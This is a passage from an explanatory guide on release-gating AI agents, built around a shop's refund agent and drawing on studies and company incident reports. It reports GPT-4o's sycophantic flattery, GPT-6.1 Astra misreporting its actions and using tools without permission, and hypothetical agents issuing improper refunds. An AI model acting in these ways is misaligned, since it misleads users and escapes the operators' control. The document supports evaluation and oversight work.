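2. **Human review.** If the result is still inconclusive, staff read the transcripts of every task on which the versions differ. Four new failures with the same cause, such as a misread gift receipt, are a good reason to fix the prompt before release, even if the test isn't significant.
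3. **Staged release.** If staff find no such cause, the new version handles 5% of refund requests, and a person approves each refund. The old version handles the rest, so the team can compare them over the same period.

The staged release can be slow. With 400 refund requests a day, the new version would get 20, so the team would need about 11 days to collect the 217 conversations needed to detect a 10-point fall. A single improper refund that reaches the approval step ends the stage early. If the evidence is still inconclusive at the end of the stage, the manager responsible for refunds decides and records the reason. The old version stays in place until then.

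Developers also may not rerun the gate on a blocked version unless they have changed it. A test with 90% power passes a regressed agent 10% of the time, so a developer allowed three tries would get that agent released 27% of the time.

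## Evidence from deployed agents and release decisions

The shop's gate relies on a golden dataset, but Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents and found that 15 had no such dataset. These 15 teams relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users and compare the results.

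### How teams evaluate agents in practice

The study ran from April to November 2025. Pan and colleagues started with large technology companies in their professional network, then added startups and companies in other industries. Fourteen of the 20 agents were in production and six were in pilots. The researchers also ran an online survey, which they advertised at AI events, in an online course and on social media. Of the 306 respondents, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot, and only 31 of those answered the question about evaluation methods.

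Among these 31, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. The gap between LLM judges and rule-based checks is only three respondents, so it could easily be chance. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share that used human review at all. It also includes people who approve an agent's actions in production, which is a safeguard during use rather than a test before release.

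Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people check outputs. The judge rated its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the responses with low confidence ratings plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence rating is high, and a team that reviewed only the low-rated responses would miss those mistakes.

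The teams gave several reasons for not having a benchmark. In regulated fields there was little public data, and experts needed months to collect and label their own. One company that builds voice agents gives each client different tools and dialogue, so tasks written for one client don't suit the next. Others had to wait too long to find out whether the agent was right. If an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval makes a mistake, for instance, no one may notice until someone loses money or a patient's approval is late. One team used no automated evaluation and adjusted the agent by hand for each client in response to feedback.

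These reasons hardly apply to the refund agent. The shop has one return policy and four tools, and its order database immediately shows whether the agent issued a refund. The shop's situation is closer to that of the five teams that built a benchmark. Four of them built theirs from existing material, such as logs, test cases and support tickets, and the fifth had experts label new tasks.

Many of the teams without benchmarks needed them less because they limited what their agents could do alone. In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served the company's own employees. Interviewed teams said they released agents internally first because mistakes did less harm there and colleagues could supervise. Some agents could only read data or suggest an action for an engineer to carry out. Several teams whose agents could make changes ran them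 in a sandbox, with rule-based checks before any change reached production. A refund agent that pays strangers without anyone's approval has none of these protections, so the survey gives no evidence that the shop could do without tests.

Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the survey probably over-represents people the researchers knew. The study also left out agents that never reached a pilot, so it can't show whether teams with better tests are more likely to succeed. The evidence is a year old, so practice may have changed.

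The ten open-source agents that Xiong and colleagues examined all had test suites, but these caught only about a third of the planted faults.

### A judge with no connection to the gate

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang and colleagues explain how an automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. The agent being tested, which also had an LLM judge, takes food orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each from 34 kinds of scenario, such as large orders, cancellations and dietary restrictions.

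The judge marked each conversation as pass or fail on three criteria: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, whether it kept to the brand's voice, and whether it personalised its replies. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. But the gate used neither the marks nor the notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a fixed assertion about a particular turn.

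Zhang and colleagues examined 220 conversations, 125 of which had a note from the judge. By a keyword count, 114 notes described a problem with the cart or with order confirmation, and the judge had recorded 113 of those under brand voice. The gate failed none of the 220 conversations. It had failed 121 of an earlier set of 381, all because the agent hadn't responded.

In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy before confirming. The rubric had no safety criterion, so this kind of failure also ended up under brand voice. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers identified across all batches concerned matters the rubric left out: keeping track of the cart and the conversation, obeying guardrails, recovering from errors, and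 safety.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects and that the rubric and the gate discarded its observations. The code and logs strongly support the claim that the observations were discarded. It is less certain that the judge often detected real defects, because the study didn't measure how many of the 125 notes were correct. Two annotators independently read 80 of the generated conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), while the judge wrote notes on 57% of the larger set. Unless both annotators missed many defects, many of the notes must have been false alarms. A gate that failed every conversation with a note would then block nearly every release, so the team would need to calibrate the notes before using them.

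The shop can easily check whether its judge's verdicts reach the release gate. It could take a saved transcript in which the agent promises a refund that the customer isn't owed, run it through the whole pipeline and see whether the gate blocks the release. If the judge flags the promise and the release still goes ahead, the fault is in the connection between the judge and the gate. It would be sensible to run this test for every criterion that is supposed to block a release, and again whenever someone changes the rubric.

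The 0-for-23 result comes from one company, one agent and one brand, and all three researchers work for the company. The count of 23 defects depends on a single analyst's judgment. An unusually high share of the generated conversations required the agent to remember something from earlier, which is where the gate did worst, so it might catch a larger share of defects with ordinary customers. The true number of defects may also be higher than 23. In the 80-conversation check, the two annotators flagged 16 conversations between them but agreed on only eight.

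### Confirmed orders that the agent never placed

In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues describe a serious regression that the same agent had in production. The agent may place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. It had occasionally ordered without confirmation, so the developers tightened the rule. The new version overcorrected. In about half of the conversations from the affected period, the customer confirmed the order but the agent never called `create_order`.

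The judge's overall results barely changed, and people found the regression by reading transcripts. The component suite couldn't have caught it because it had no routing cases. Zhang and colleagues propose a test that requires an order after every explicit confirmation. Checking the final state of the database would also have caught the regression, because the expected order was missing.

A test for the original bug would not have caught this, because an agent that never places orders passes it. If the developers respond to an improper refund with a stricter prompt, the refund agent could easily stop issuing refunds too, so the team should run both the late-return task and its pair after every such fix.

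### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. GPT-4o in ChatGPT was more of a chatbot than an agent, but OpenAI tested the update in layers much like the shop's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automated evaluations, hands-on testing by in-house experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test.

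OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company decided to release the new version based on the positive evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions.

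The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added those ratings to the model's training. People often like to hear that they are right, so a sycophantic model can do well in both training and the test. The shop would have the same problem if it judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction, because an agent that refunded every late return would probably score highest.

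The testers' doubts also carried too little weight in the decision. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and a bad result didn't directly stop a release. Afterwards, it decided that behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, could block a launch even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates.

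Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI's early view was that several of them together had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. A team that tests a new prompt, a new model and a new tool description one at a time still needs to test the combination it will release.

### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's responses worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, then released them to a small group of users first. None of these steps revealed the bugs. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints, and Anthropic opened an investigation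 only in late August.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how traffic was distributed later raised this to 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, the bug would have been almost impossible to detect in an average score, because the score would have fallen by less than one point even if every misrouted request had failed. Some users were affected much more than the average suggests, because once a request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too.

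The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, or produced obvious syntax errors in code. The third sometimes made the software that picks the next word discard the most probable one. A workaround for another problem had hidden this bug for months, until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

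Anthropic says its evaluations missed these problems mainly because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a fault. A final-state check can miss faults for the same reason. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test needs no golden dataset or judge, so the shop could run one on every reply its agent sends.

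A second group of faults affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes, each of which got past the tests for a different reason.

The first change lowered the default amount of reasoning, because the agent sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's evaluations had shown that responses would be much faster but slightly worse, and the company misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality. No test suite can answer that kind of question, because it depends on what customers value.

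The second was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and cost. Instead it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

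Simulated conversations are likely to miss this sort of bug because the simulated customer always answers at once. The shop could write a few tasks in which the customer gives the order number, stops replying for two hours and then asks about the refund. If the harness controls the test clock, it can skip the two-hour wait.

The third change added a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. With so many evaluations, a single drop could be chance, though a drop for both models makes that less likely. Restoring the old prompt was easy, so it made sense not to wait for more evidence.

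Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it has added gradual rollouts and *soak periods*, in which a change runs for some time before the company releases it more widely. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get, since those testing a different build can miss faults in the public one.

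The table shows how long each fault lasted, counted from its release to the first fix or rollback.

| Fault | Released | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Most probable word dropped | 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 |
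| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on the length of text | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Users easily recognised the change in GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI acted within days. The misrouting was rare at first and lasted a month. The length limits also lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced them. Even a four-day fault in the refund agent could be expensive. If the shop handles 400 refund requests a day and a new version wrongly pays out on 2% of them, it will make 32 improper refunds in that time. Customers wouldn't complain about these refunds as users complained to Anthropic, so the shop needs to check its refunds against `check_eligibility` every day.

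### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was also less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe.

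Both faults would matter in a refund agent. The first would be telling a customer that the money is on its way without having called `issue_refund`, and the second would be issuing a refund when the customer has only asked whether one is possible. A single average over all tasks could easily hide either fault behind the model's gain in ability. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already described the model as state of the art in several fields. OpenAI's decision to shelve it works like the shop's critical-case rule.

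The sycophancy affair may partly explain the cancellation, since OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But the evidence was also stronger this time. The 2026 tests showed a decline from the previous model, whereas in 2025 the scores were good and the company had only a few testers' impressions to set against them. The cancellation also followed a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving at several companies, which probably made caution easier to defend.

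OpenAI said it would concentrate on making later, more capable models safer. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which calls for alignment tests and close monitoring when the company's own staff start to use a model, before any public release. That seems right for agents, because an agent with access to a company's internal systems can do damage long before customers see it. The shop should test a new refund agent before connecting it to the live order database, even for a staff trial.

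### Why incidents don't reveal how much a gate prevents

Six of the seven faults in the table reached users after the company had tested the change and decided to release it, or after its tests had detected no problem. The seventh was a trade-off that the company knew about. These cases don't show that such tests rarely work, because companies write public accounts of faults that customers noticed. When a test stops a bad change, a developer fixes it and nobody outside the team hears about it. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception because OpenAI had already announced the model's strengths and the press was following it.

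Suppose two shops each make 200 changes to their refund agents in a year. In each shop, the release gate blocks 17 versions and there are three incidents. In the first shop, 20 versions are harmful and the gate blocks 17 of them, so its recall is 85%. In the second, only three are harmful, the gate misses all three, and the 17 versions it blocks are fine. The block and incident counts don't show that the second gate only delayed good releases.

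Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the blocked versions were faulty, which is hard to determine if they were never released. OpenAI's tests indicate that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, but nobody can observe how much harm it would have done in ChatGPT, or whether monitoring would have caught it early.

Rerunning a release gate on old incidents only partly shows how well it catches faults. After a bug that deleted old reasoning, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused it. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is evidence that the newer reviewer can catch this kind of mistake. But past incidents are the faults that earlier checks missed, so a team that measured its old gate on them would get a recall of zero, no matter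 how many other faults the gate had stopped.

The shop could get better evidence by keeping every version that the gate blocks and running a sample of them in a shadow test. If the blocked versions attempt more forbidden refunds than the released ones, the gate is stopping real faults, and the difference gives a rough idea of how many improper payments it prevents. Staff should also read a random sample of live conversations from released versions, because a harmful version that causes no complaints would otherwise count as a success.
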